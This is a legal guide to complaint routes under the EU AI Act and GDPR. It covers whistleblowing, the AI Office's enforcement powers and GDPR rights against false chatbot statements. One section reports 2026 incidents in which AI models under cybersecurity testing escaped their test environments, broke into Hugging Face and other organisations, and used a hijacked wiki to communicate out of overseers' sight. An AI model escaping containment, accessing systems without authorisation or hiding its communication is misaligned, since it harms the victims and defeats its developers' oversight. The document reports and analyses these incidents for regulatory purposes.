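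People with a professional connection to the provider can use a separate whistleblower tool, which lets them report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission. The tool launched in late November 2025, and those eligible include employees, contractors, shareholders and board members (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). Legal protection against retaliation followed on 2 August 2026 (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025). None of the four example people could use the tool merely because a system harmed them. But an engineer who knows that managers ignored warnings about an image generator could use it, and that evidence might be more useful than many outside complaints.

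### Complaining to a national authority

Since 29 July 2026, Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), has been the single contact point for complaints about any breach of the AI Act. It is also the default market surveillance authority. It handles complaints about many workplace systems itself and forwards others. When it forwards a complaint, section 8 of the German implementing law (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) requires it to tell the complainant and to name the market surveillance authority responsible.

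If the mortgage applicant's bank is in Frankfurt, for example, the regulator would forward her complaint to BaFin, the financial supervisor. A complaint about a state government's hiring software would go to an authority in that state. If the applicant's complaint also concerns discrimination, a copy may go to a public body that enforces equality law. This could help her because Article 77 of the AI Act gives such bodies a right she doesn't have. If they need documents for their work, they can obtain them from the market surveillance authority or have it request them from the company.

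Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, tells individuals on its questions and answers page that they may complain to the market surveillance authority, which takes complaints into account in its work. This closely follows Article 85.

### Which breaches a person can report now

A complaint has to concern a duty that already applies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that enforcement of the Act's bans on certain AI practices and of the transparency rules in Article 50 began on 2 August. Most other duties that would matter to the applicant take effect later.

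| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation and certain kinds of social scoring | Now; the ban on sexual-image generators since 2 December 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system; labelling deepfakes | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Putting machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Since 2 August 2026; since 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by then |
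| Most duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Most duties for high-risk systems in Annex I products | From 2 August 2028 |

Article 111(2) exempts older systems, so many complaints about hiring and credit systems may fail even after December 2027. A complainant will need to find out when the system first went on sale, and she will probably have to get that date from the provider.

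The Act already prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace. If an AI system scored a job candidate's "enthusiasm" from her face in a video interview, she can therefore complain now. A candidate who suspects that a CV filter was inaccurate or biased cannot yet rely on the Act's high-risk rules and would need to use discrimination law or the GDPR instead.

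The transparency rules offer limited help to people who are not using the AI system themselves. Providers must ensure that chatbots inform users they are dealing with an AI system, but this does not help someone the chatbot talks about. Deployers must label deepfakes, but the student's classmate acted privately and so does not count as a deployer. The provider of the image tool must mark its output as AI-generated, and the student can complain if the mark is missing, but a mark only helps others recognise the picture as fake.

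It is less clear whether an applicant can complain that a bank ignored her request for an explanation under Article 86. *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (Blinn, 2026), a statement to the German parliament for the consumer federation vzbv, argued that market surveillance authorities must enforce that right and asked lawmakers to make this explicit. This seems the natural reading, since Article 85 allows complaints about any infringement of the Act. But the bank could argue that Article 86 does not yet apply to its system.

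### What a complaint can set off

Article 75a(2), which the Omnibus added, expressly allows the AI Office to use its powers after receiving a complaint under Article 85, even before it opens a formal investigation. The Office can demand information, order a company to explain its system and give access to it, and require the company to keep relevant data. It can also inspect offices, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. These powers are the main reason to complain for someone who cannot find out how a system works.

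If the AI Office finds a breach, it sends the company its preliminary findings and may then impose a fine and order the company to comply. The maximum fine for most breaches other than prohibited practices is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If the company does not obey, the AI Office can add penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The fines and penalties go into the EU budget.

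The case may also end in a deal. Under Article 75b, a company can offer commitments, such as blocking certain kinds of image request, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case without finding a breach. The article does not require the Office to ask the complainant first. The Office can reopen the case "upon request" if the company breaks its commitments, if the facts have materially changed, or if the company supplied incomplete or misleading information. The article does not limit who may make that request, so a complainant who sees the same images again can ask the Office to reopen the case, quoting her reference number.

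A complaint to a national authority, unlike one to the AI Office, can also trigger a deadline for the AI Office to respond. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a breach by a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The AI Office must then tell the national authorities within four months whether it will act, or why not. It does not owe the complainant a reply. She could ask her national authority to send such a request and tell her the answer, but the authority does not have to agree. The request has to name the company and set out the facts, the provisions it allegedly broke and the reasons for suspicion, so she can help by organising her complaint in the same way.

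The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and commitments, including the companies' names, but the Act does not require it to publish complaints or its reasons for not acting on them. Outsiders may therefore learn little about how often complaints are filed, and a complaint that leads to no action may never become public unless the person who filed it announces it.

### Why the right is so limited

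The AI Act borrows much of its structure from product safety law, in which authorities look for dangerous products rather than settle disputes between a company and each person it has harmed. This lets an authority deal with a defect affecting a million people in one investigation, and act on a tip from someone who suffered no harm. If it had to issue a formal decision on every complaint, it would probably need to restrict who may complain, as the GDPR does by limiting complaints to people whose data is involved. Otherwise competitors could tie up its staff with complaints about one another.

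Lawmakers also assumed that people who suffer harm have other options. Recital 170 says that EU and national law "already" provide effective remedies. On this view, giving the applicant a second full procedure could lead two authorities to decide the same dispute differently. The Omnibus similarly warns in its recitals against overlapping enforcement and against punishing a company twice for the same conduct.

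Consumer groups are less satisfied. vzbv (2025) complained that the Act gives consumers few individual rights, essentially the rights to complain and to receive an explanation, and argued that people need a simple complaints portal and practical help to use even these. In March 2026, Blinn objected that the German government had removed from its bill a requirement that the complaints system be easy to use, leaving only a reference to accessibility standards for people with disabilities. Blinn also warned of "Behörden-Ping-Pong", with authorities passing people back and forth, and proposed that the Bundesnetzagentur remain their contact throughout, as it does for complaints under the DSA. The law's supporters can answer that people no longer have to work out which authority is responsible, and that the Bundesnetzagentur must tell them where it has sent their complaint, but the authority that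 receives it may still be slow or hard to reach.

The argument from existing remedies is convincing for the mortgage applicant, who can use the GDPR. It is weaker for duties that exist only in the AI Act, such as the duty to put machine-readable marks on generated images. If an authority ignores the student's complaint about a missing mark, data protection law may give her no equivalent claim. The risk of conflicting decisions also doesn't explain why complainants have no right to a reply. An authority could tell them within a fixed time whether it will investigate, which would not require it to decide anyone's dispute. The AI Office already has to do this when a national authority makes the request.

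## Complaints about general-purpose and frontier models under the AI Act

Only companies that build AI products on a general-purpose model can formally complain that its developer has broken the AI Act's rules on models. Anyone else, including members of the public, has to persuade another person or body to raise the problem, or write to the AI Office and hope that it acts. This restriction matters most when the harm comes from the model itself. For example, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into the systems of outside organisations.

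### What the Act requires of model developers

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models, although it exempts most open-source developers from some of the paperwork. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

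| Duty | Which models | Who can see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its testing | All | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Explain what the model can and cannot do | All | Downstream providers |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | All | The AI Office, on request |
| Publish a summary of the training data | All | Everyone |
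| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Systemic risk | The AI Office, on request |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Systemic risk | The AI Office, on request |
| Report serious incidents without undue delay | Systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | Systemic risk | The AI Office, on request |

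The training-data summary is the only one of these that the Act makes public. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it should help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. A photographer might learn from it that a developer collected data from a site that hosts her work, but the student probably couldn't find out whether a particular holiday photograph was included. Many developers had published only cursory information or none by August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

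Article 55 deals with large-scale harm. The European Commission's examples are chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A chatbot's false statement about one man would not normally qualify.

These duties began to apply in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. They can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the signatories, but Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

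Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model on the EU market. It can also impose fines, with the same maximum as most other breaches of the Act. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, said that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own", The Next Web reported.

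### Who can complain about a model

Suppose the student's classmate made the picture of her with a chatbot whose developer also built the underlying model. The ban on sexual-image generators covers tools made for that purpose. According to a recital in the Digital Omnibus on AI, it also covers a general-purpose tool if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. She can therefore complain to the AI Office that the chatbot, as an AI system, lacks adequate safeguards.

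She may also suspect that the company never properly assessed the risk that people would use its model to make such images on a large scale. That would fall under Article 55, which the AI Office's public complaint form does not cover. She can therefore formally complain about only one of the two issues, although the office supervises the company on both.

The student loses fairly little, because a complaint about the chatbot could lead to the safeguards she wants. The bystander is worse off. If a stranger used a chatbot to help hack the bystander's computer, the bystander would struggle to find any rule on AI systems that the chatbot's provider had broken. The AI Act does not specifically prohibit a chatbot from helping a hacker. The closest duty is in Article 55, which requires the model's developer to assess and reduce the risk of cyberattacks.

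Article 85 allows complaints about any infringement of the Act, so the bystander could argue that the form is narrower than the law. But complaints under Article 85 go to market surveillance authorities. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on models, so a national authority that accepted his complaint could not act on it alone.

Article 89(2) gives downstream providers a formal right to complain, which they exercise by emailing a signed form to the AI Office. According to the European Commission, the complainant must explain why it counts as a downstream provider and give enough information for officials to assess the alleged breach. Article 89 also requires it to identify the developer's point of contact, the relevant facts and the provisions at issue. The model must be on the EU market. The AI Office says it will examine the information and tell the downstream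 provider if the complaint is ineligible, but Article 89 sets no deadline for a decision.

Giving this right to downstream providers makes some sense, because they depend on the documentation that Article 53 requires developers to give them and are likely to notice if it is missing. But they also depend on the developer for the model, and a small company may hesitate to report its main supplier.

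A company whose product runs on one developer's model may be able to complain about another developer under Article 89(2). Neither the article nor the Commission's page contains a requirement that the complaint concern the company's own supplier, though the AI Office might reject this reading.

### Indirect ways to reach the AI Office

An affected person who is not a downstream provider can look for one willing to complain. The provider needs its own grounds for suspecting a breach, but the affected person can supply evidence, such as screenshots showing that the same harmful request works in several apps built on the same model. A provider whose customers have also been harmed has the most reason to help.

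She can also approach a national authority. The new Article 75(2a) requires the AI Office to answer an authority's reasoned request within four months, but only for AI systems that the Office supervises. It could still help if a chatbot and its model come from the same company, because an inquiry into the chatbot may lead officials to the model. For a problem with the model alone, the authority has to use Article 88(2), which lets it ask the Commission to use its powers over models if that is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. Article 88(2) sets no deadline for a reply.

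Another possibility is the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name the developer's point of contact and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office may then use its powers but does not have to.

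The public has no right to demand an alert. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that panel members do not take instructions from anyone. But their declarations of interests are public, so a charity or researcher can find out who the members are and send evidence to someone with relevant expertise. A single ruined computer would probably not be enough to prompt an alert, but similar attacks on people in several countries, all traced to one model, might be.

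People who work with a model developer can also report breaches of these rules through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. Some evidence may reach the Office only this way, since outsiders cannot see a developer's risk assessments.

Finally, anyone can write to the AI Office. A Commission official told Soares that the Office would monitor concerns raised by national regulators and EU citizens, but the AI Act does not require it to investigate or reply. A letter needs no special form, though it should be as specific as a complaint about an AI system.

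In November, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain used an open letter to urge EU leaders to follow up the AI Office's questions to developers with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations (letter summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### The intrusions disclosed in summer 2026

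On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). DW reported that OpenAI had been testing the models' cybersecurity abilities.

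Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", but he asked it to release full records of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million in computing power to AI defences. Shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

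It is less clear who else was affected. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) lists four other platforms and says the models extracted data. An earlier entry in the same incident monitor, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), says no customer data was stolen. Both may be right if the extracted data did not belong to customers, but the summaries are AI-generated and may be wrong.

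OpenAI's models had also reached outside systems earlier in the year. In May, models under test interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the AI Act required about this incident, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). OpenAI did report that its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to message one another. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when that report arrived (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

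Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reported that Anthropic found six problematic runs across three incidents, the earliest in April. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed research model. Anthropic said they had "gained unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). In September, Google said that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a test.

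A victim may therefore need the developer's help to find out what happened. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself but could not identify the model behind it. Anthropic found its April incident only when it reviewed its records in July. A person whose data was stored on a hacked platform would probably know even less.

### What the AI Office has asked the companies

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with the two companies by 31 July. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

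Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Office's safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of models after release. The Office separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Such requests are a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, according to AFP. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply, Euractiv reported.

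Virkkunen did not name the companies. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and linked the requests to the intrusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

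The Commission asked both companies for more information in November. A spokesperson said it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security practices in response. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. None of these sources mentions a finding that either company broke the AI Act.

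### Whether the Act covers models under test

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The companies' best argument is that the intrusions happened during this kind of work.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. Scannell thinks that an escaped agent has hardly been "put into service" and that lawmakers never envisaged the problem. Küsters also concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face intrusion probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

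A company that never releases a model may have no duties for that model under Articles 53 to 55 of the Act. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. The Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market.

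The Commission takes a broader view. An official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the intrusion affected customers in the EU, according to the same report. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It also told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run.

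The comparison with a virus explains why regulators would want to act, but it does not show that the Act lets them. The exemption depends on whether the model has reached the market, not on whether a test affects the market. The lifecycle argument is stronger for a model that the developer later releases than for one that stays in the laboratory, because the duty to assess the released model's risks could extend back to its training.

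The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, so the Act still covers it. The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the model reached other people's computers. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

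The Commission has a better argument about models that were already on sale. Digital SME Alliance, a European association of small technology companies, notes that one of the models in the Hugging Face intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a released product available in Europe. If it was on the EU market at the time of the test, OpenAI cannot easily say that the test came before its release. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a different version. The test ran without the restrictions that normally stop its models from "pursuing high-risk cyber activity", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. But removing a safeguard does not obviously turn a released model into a new one.

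The exemption therefore probably protects developers when only unreleased models are involved, but much less when a released model is involved. No court has decided the question, and OpenAI's report on the German wiki does not settle it, since a company may report an incident as a precaution without accepting that it had to.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies are keeping their promises under the Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to reassessing risks after serious incidents and to adding safeguards when risks become unacceptable. Checking these commitments would let the AI Office examine the companies' responses without first deciding whether the test was exempt. However, the Code is a way to show compliance with the Act, so it cannot easily create duties for models that the Act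 excludes.

### What a hacked organisation can ask for

An organisation does not gain a right to complain about a developer's duties under Article 55 just because the developer's model has entered its systems. A downstream provider can try the formal channel, and a software company may well be one because it has a product built on a general-purpose model. An organisation that is not a downstream provider can write to the AI Office and ask its national authority to raise the matter under Article 88(2).

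In either case, it could ask the AI Office to:

- find out whether the developer reported the incident, and how quickly
- demand the developer's records of what the model did
- evaluate the model, if the developer has released it in the EU
- require better precautions, such as the limits on internet access that Pandit proposes
- restrict or recall a released model if the developer cannot make it safe.

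The organisation should explain which of its customers, staff or computers in the EU were affected, because the Commission's case for applying the Act depends on effects there. It should also describe the damage in detail, because the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to certain kinds of harm, including serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The loss of customers' personal data might count as such a breach. If the organisation stopped the intrusion before it did much damage, the incident might not meet the definition.

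The Act gives the organisation no right to see what the developer tells the Office, so it should ask the developer directly, as Delangue did, for any records it needs to repair its systems or warn its customers. It should also keep its own logs. It can also go to the police or sue. A legal nonprofit has already sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face intrusion.

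## Using data protection law against false statements and unlawful data use

The GDPR is more useful than the AI Act to the man a chatbot called a convicted thief, because it requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. It protects anyone whose personal data an organisation processes, including people who have never used its products, and he can invoke it directly against the company that developed the model. Getting a regulator to act is harder. Two complaints by the privacy group noyb against OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT were still undecided in autumn 2026, one of them more than two years after it was filed.

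### What the GDPR lets him ask for

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information about an identifiable person, whether or not it is true. A false statement that a named man has a conviction for theft is therefore his personal data. Article 5(1)(d) requires the controller to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it.

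If the neighbour used an app that another company built on the developer's model, both companies may be controllers, with the app's owner responsible for the answer and the developer for the training. The man should write to both. He probably has no GDPR claim against the neighbour, because the regulation does not cover purely personal activities.

| Right | What the man can ask for | Main limit |
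|---|---|---|
| Rectification (Article 16) | Correction of the false statement | The company may say it cannot edit one fact in a model |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion of the statement, and of data the company had no right to use | Freedom of expression, among other interests, can outweigh it |
| Restriction (Article 18) | A halt to most uses of the disputed data while the company checks it | Temporary |
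| Objection (Article 21) | An end to the use of his data for training or answers, for reasons specific to his situation | The company can refuse if it has compelling grounds |

Developers usually justify training on web pages by their "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not require consent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, explained the test in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. Those people's reasonable expectations also count, which helps someone who has had no dealings with the developer and may not even know that their name is online. If the developer fails the test, that person can ask it to delete their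 data.

If the company refuses or does not answer within a month, he can complain for free under Article 77 to the data protection authority where he lives, where he works or where the breach took place. Under Article 80 he can have a non-profit organisation complain for him, and some countries also let such organisations complain without an individual's mandate. Companies sometimes object that the organisation is the real complainant. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* reports that in July 2026 the EDPB overruled the Belgian authority, which had dismissed a complaint about cookie banners because noyb was clearly driving it.

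### Recording an answer that changes

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because it generates text partly at random. The answer may also depend on whether the chatbot searches the web, what it has stored about the user, and which version of the model is running. The company may therefore reply that it cannot reproduce the statement.

The man should first ask his neighbour for a screenshot and, if the chatbot offers one, a link to the conversation. noyb included such a link in its complaint about ChatGPT. He should save a copy as well, because the link may stop working if the neighbour deletes the chat. Then someone should repeat the question in new chats and write down every result, including the harmless ones. A neutral question such as "Who is he?" is better evidence than "What did he steal?", which invites the chatbot to invent a theft. His record might look like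 this:

| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | Neighbour's chat, web search off | Theft conviction |
| 2 December 2026 | Ten new chats, same question, web search off | Theft conviction in four, no information in five, a different man in one |
| 2 December 2026 | Ten new chats, same question, web search on | No mention of a crime |

This record would show that the neighbour's answer was not a one-off, and that web search hides the problem without removing it. He can repeat the tests after the company says it has fixed the error. It is safer to have a friend or an organisation run them, or to use a chatbot that needs no account, because opening an account could bind him to terms that complicate a later lawsuit. He should avoid posting the screenshot publicly, because a chatbot that searches the web might find it.

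His letter to the company could read:

> On 1 December 2026 your chatbot told my neighbour that I have a conviction for theft. I have no criminal record. I attach the conversation and the results of 20 further tests. Please correct this under Article 16 of the GDPR and erase the false statement under Article 17. Please restrict your use of the data under Article 18 until you have checked it. I also object under Article 21 to your using my data to train your models or to answer questions about me, because the false accusation is damaging my reputation where I live. Under Article 15, please send me the data you hold about me and tell me where you got it. Please say whether you have blocked the answer, changed the model, or removed my data from future training, and whether any change also applies to other companies' products that use the model.

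### The complaints about ChatGPT

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian father of three sons, has no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that the answer gave his real home town and that Holmen said it got the age gap between the boys roughly right.

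noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. (Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR.) It made one legal claim, that OpenAI had broken the accuracy principle. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also requested a temporary limit on the use of Holmen's data and suggested a fine. Holmen did not need to show that anyone else had read the answer, as he normally would in a defamation case.

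Holmen had already written to OpenAI, which sent him a template reply. According to the BBC, OpenAI later said that the answer came from a previous version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. OpenAI also warns users that output may be inaccurate, and noyb treats this warning as an admission that the model cannot comply with the GDPR.

OpenAI's best legal argument is probably that Article 5(1)(d) measures accuracy against the purpose of the processing. It could say that ChatGPT's purpose is to produce likely text, and that users know this. But many people use ChatGPT to look things up, and they cannot tell from a general warning which sentence is false. In May 2024, an EDPB taskforce on ChatGPT concluded that warnings are useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the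 taskforce's report contained only "preliminary views".

noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company in the hope of keeping the case in Norway. It argued that OpenAI's Dublin office mostly did sales work and had no real power over the model. The argument doesn't seem to have worked, because by 30 June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) was leading the case. About 20 months after filing, noyb still listed the complaint as pending and had logged no further step since that date.

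noyb's earlier complaint concerned a much smaller error. A public figure had repeatedly received a wrong answer when he asked ChatGPT for his birthday, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). noyb said that OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way to correct it. The GDPR gives the same right to correction for a wrong birthday as for an invented murder, but the seriousness of the harm may affect what steps are reasonable.

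This complaint also went to Ireland. noyb filed it in Austria in April 2024 and also claimed that OpenAI had not given the man access to his data. The Austrian authority attempted conciliation in May, and OpenAI replied to the access request in June, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. In September the authority decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, which reached a complaint-handling unit at the DPC in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The complaint was still pending 2 years and 5 months after filing (noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*).

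A third complaint ended without a ruling. In June 2023, a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used in training. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes what followed. OpenAI explained that it has no index of the people in its training data, and that it can search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this will not find every mention of someone. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. OpenAI also promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs.

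The complainant had told OpenAI in October 2024 that they were still dissatisfied. After OpenAI explained further, the DPC asked the complainant to say by a deadline if they were still dissatisfied, received no answer, and treated the complaint as withdrawn. The man described should therefore reply to every letter, even if only to repeat that the chatbot still calls him a thief.

### Whether a model contains personal data

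Developers and regulators disagree about whether GDPR rights apply to the model itself or only to its inputs and outputs. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts to make the model better at predicting text. Unlike a database, it has no record listing the man's name and any convictions.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. It said the parameters record only statistical relationships between fragments of words, so nobody can demand access to a model or the erasure of part of it. Under this view, people still have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, so the man could demand that the company stop its chatbot from calling him a thief.

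The EDPB disagreed in December 2024, explaining that personal data from the training material may remain "absorbed" in the parameters and that people can sometimes extract it. A model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if two risks are insignificant: that someone extracts personal data about people in the training material directly from the model, and that such data appears in response to a query, whether or not the user was looking for it. Authorities must judge each model separately, considering all the means people are reasonably likely to use.

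The EDPB seems to have the better argument. Pesch's *AI hot mess* cites studies in which researchers extracted training data from models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude, and notes that the material extracted in such research includes personal contact details. It also reports, relying on two people who attended the hearing, that the head of the Hamburg authority abandoned the earlier view in court in Cologne in May 2025.

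In that hearing, a German consumer group tried to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court let the training go ahead. According to Freshfields (2025), it reasoned that reading the GDPR's rules on sensitive data too broadly would undermine the AI Act, which recognises that generative AI needs large amounts of data. A second German court rejected a similar application in August 2025 because the matter was not urgent. Neither case was about correcting a false answer.

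Courts have answered a similar question differently in copyright cases (Hacker 2026, *AI in EU Law*). A Munich court held that OpenAI's model contained song lyrics because it could reproduce them almost completely, and compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores a simplified version of a work (Simmons & Simmons, *Do LLMs actually store data?*). In London, the High Court found that the image model Stable Diffusion did not store copies of the photographs used to train it. These rulings are only indirect guidance for the GDPR, and famous lyrics, which appear on thousands of websites, are probably easier for a model to memorise than facts about a private person.

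If a model contains personal data, an authority has more options. According to the EDPB, it can order a developer that trained the model unlawfully to erase part of the training data or, if that is impossible and the order is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. It may also consider cost and technical feasibility. An authority is therefore very unlikely to order the destruction of a frontier model because of one man's complaint.

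### Blocking an answer and correcting a model

A company that promises to fix a false statement could mean several things.

- It can put a filter on the chatbot that stops certain answers. This is quick, but the model does not change.
- It can let the chatbot search the web, so that it answers from current pages. noyb acknowledged that this might make the false story about Holmen less likely to reappear.
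- It can train the model further to change what it produces about the person. The EDPB writes of techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", and the word "attempt" is deliberate, since traces may remain.
- It can leave the person's data out of the next model's training. This does nothing to the current model.

heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* also distinguishes between blocking an answer and deleting what a model has learned. A filter may miss a misspelled name or a question in another language. It may also not cover other companies' products that use the same model. And it can block too much. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had once falsely described as having gone to prison for bribery. A filter like that silences true statements too,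 and affects everyone who shares the name.

Deleting data is not a complete answer either. The story about Holmen's sons was probably not in the training data. A model can generate a false accusation about someone whose name rarely appears in that data, and removing true facts about him might even lead to more fabrication. He should therefore focus on getting the chatbot to stop producing the accusation, and ask the company to prove that it has stopped with repeated tests. If he also wants his data removed from the model, he should request that separately and expect a longer dispute.

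### Why so many complaints go to Ireland

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. For Google, Meta, OpenAI and X, that country is Ireland. The man can still complain to his own authority, which forwards the case and passes messages between him and the DPC. Other authorities can object to a draft decision, and the EDPB settles disagreements. Exceptions exist for purely local cases and for urgent temporary measures.

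The arrangement gives a company one regulator instead of about thirty, and a ruling that covers all of Europe. But it also creates a backlog of complaints. The DPC received 315 valid cross-border complaints in 2025 and concluded 208 (Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*). noyb accuses OpenAI of opening its Dublin office to benefit from what noyb calls the DPC's "protection by inaction".

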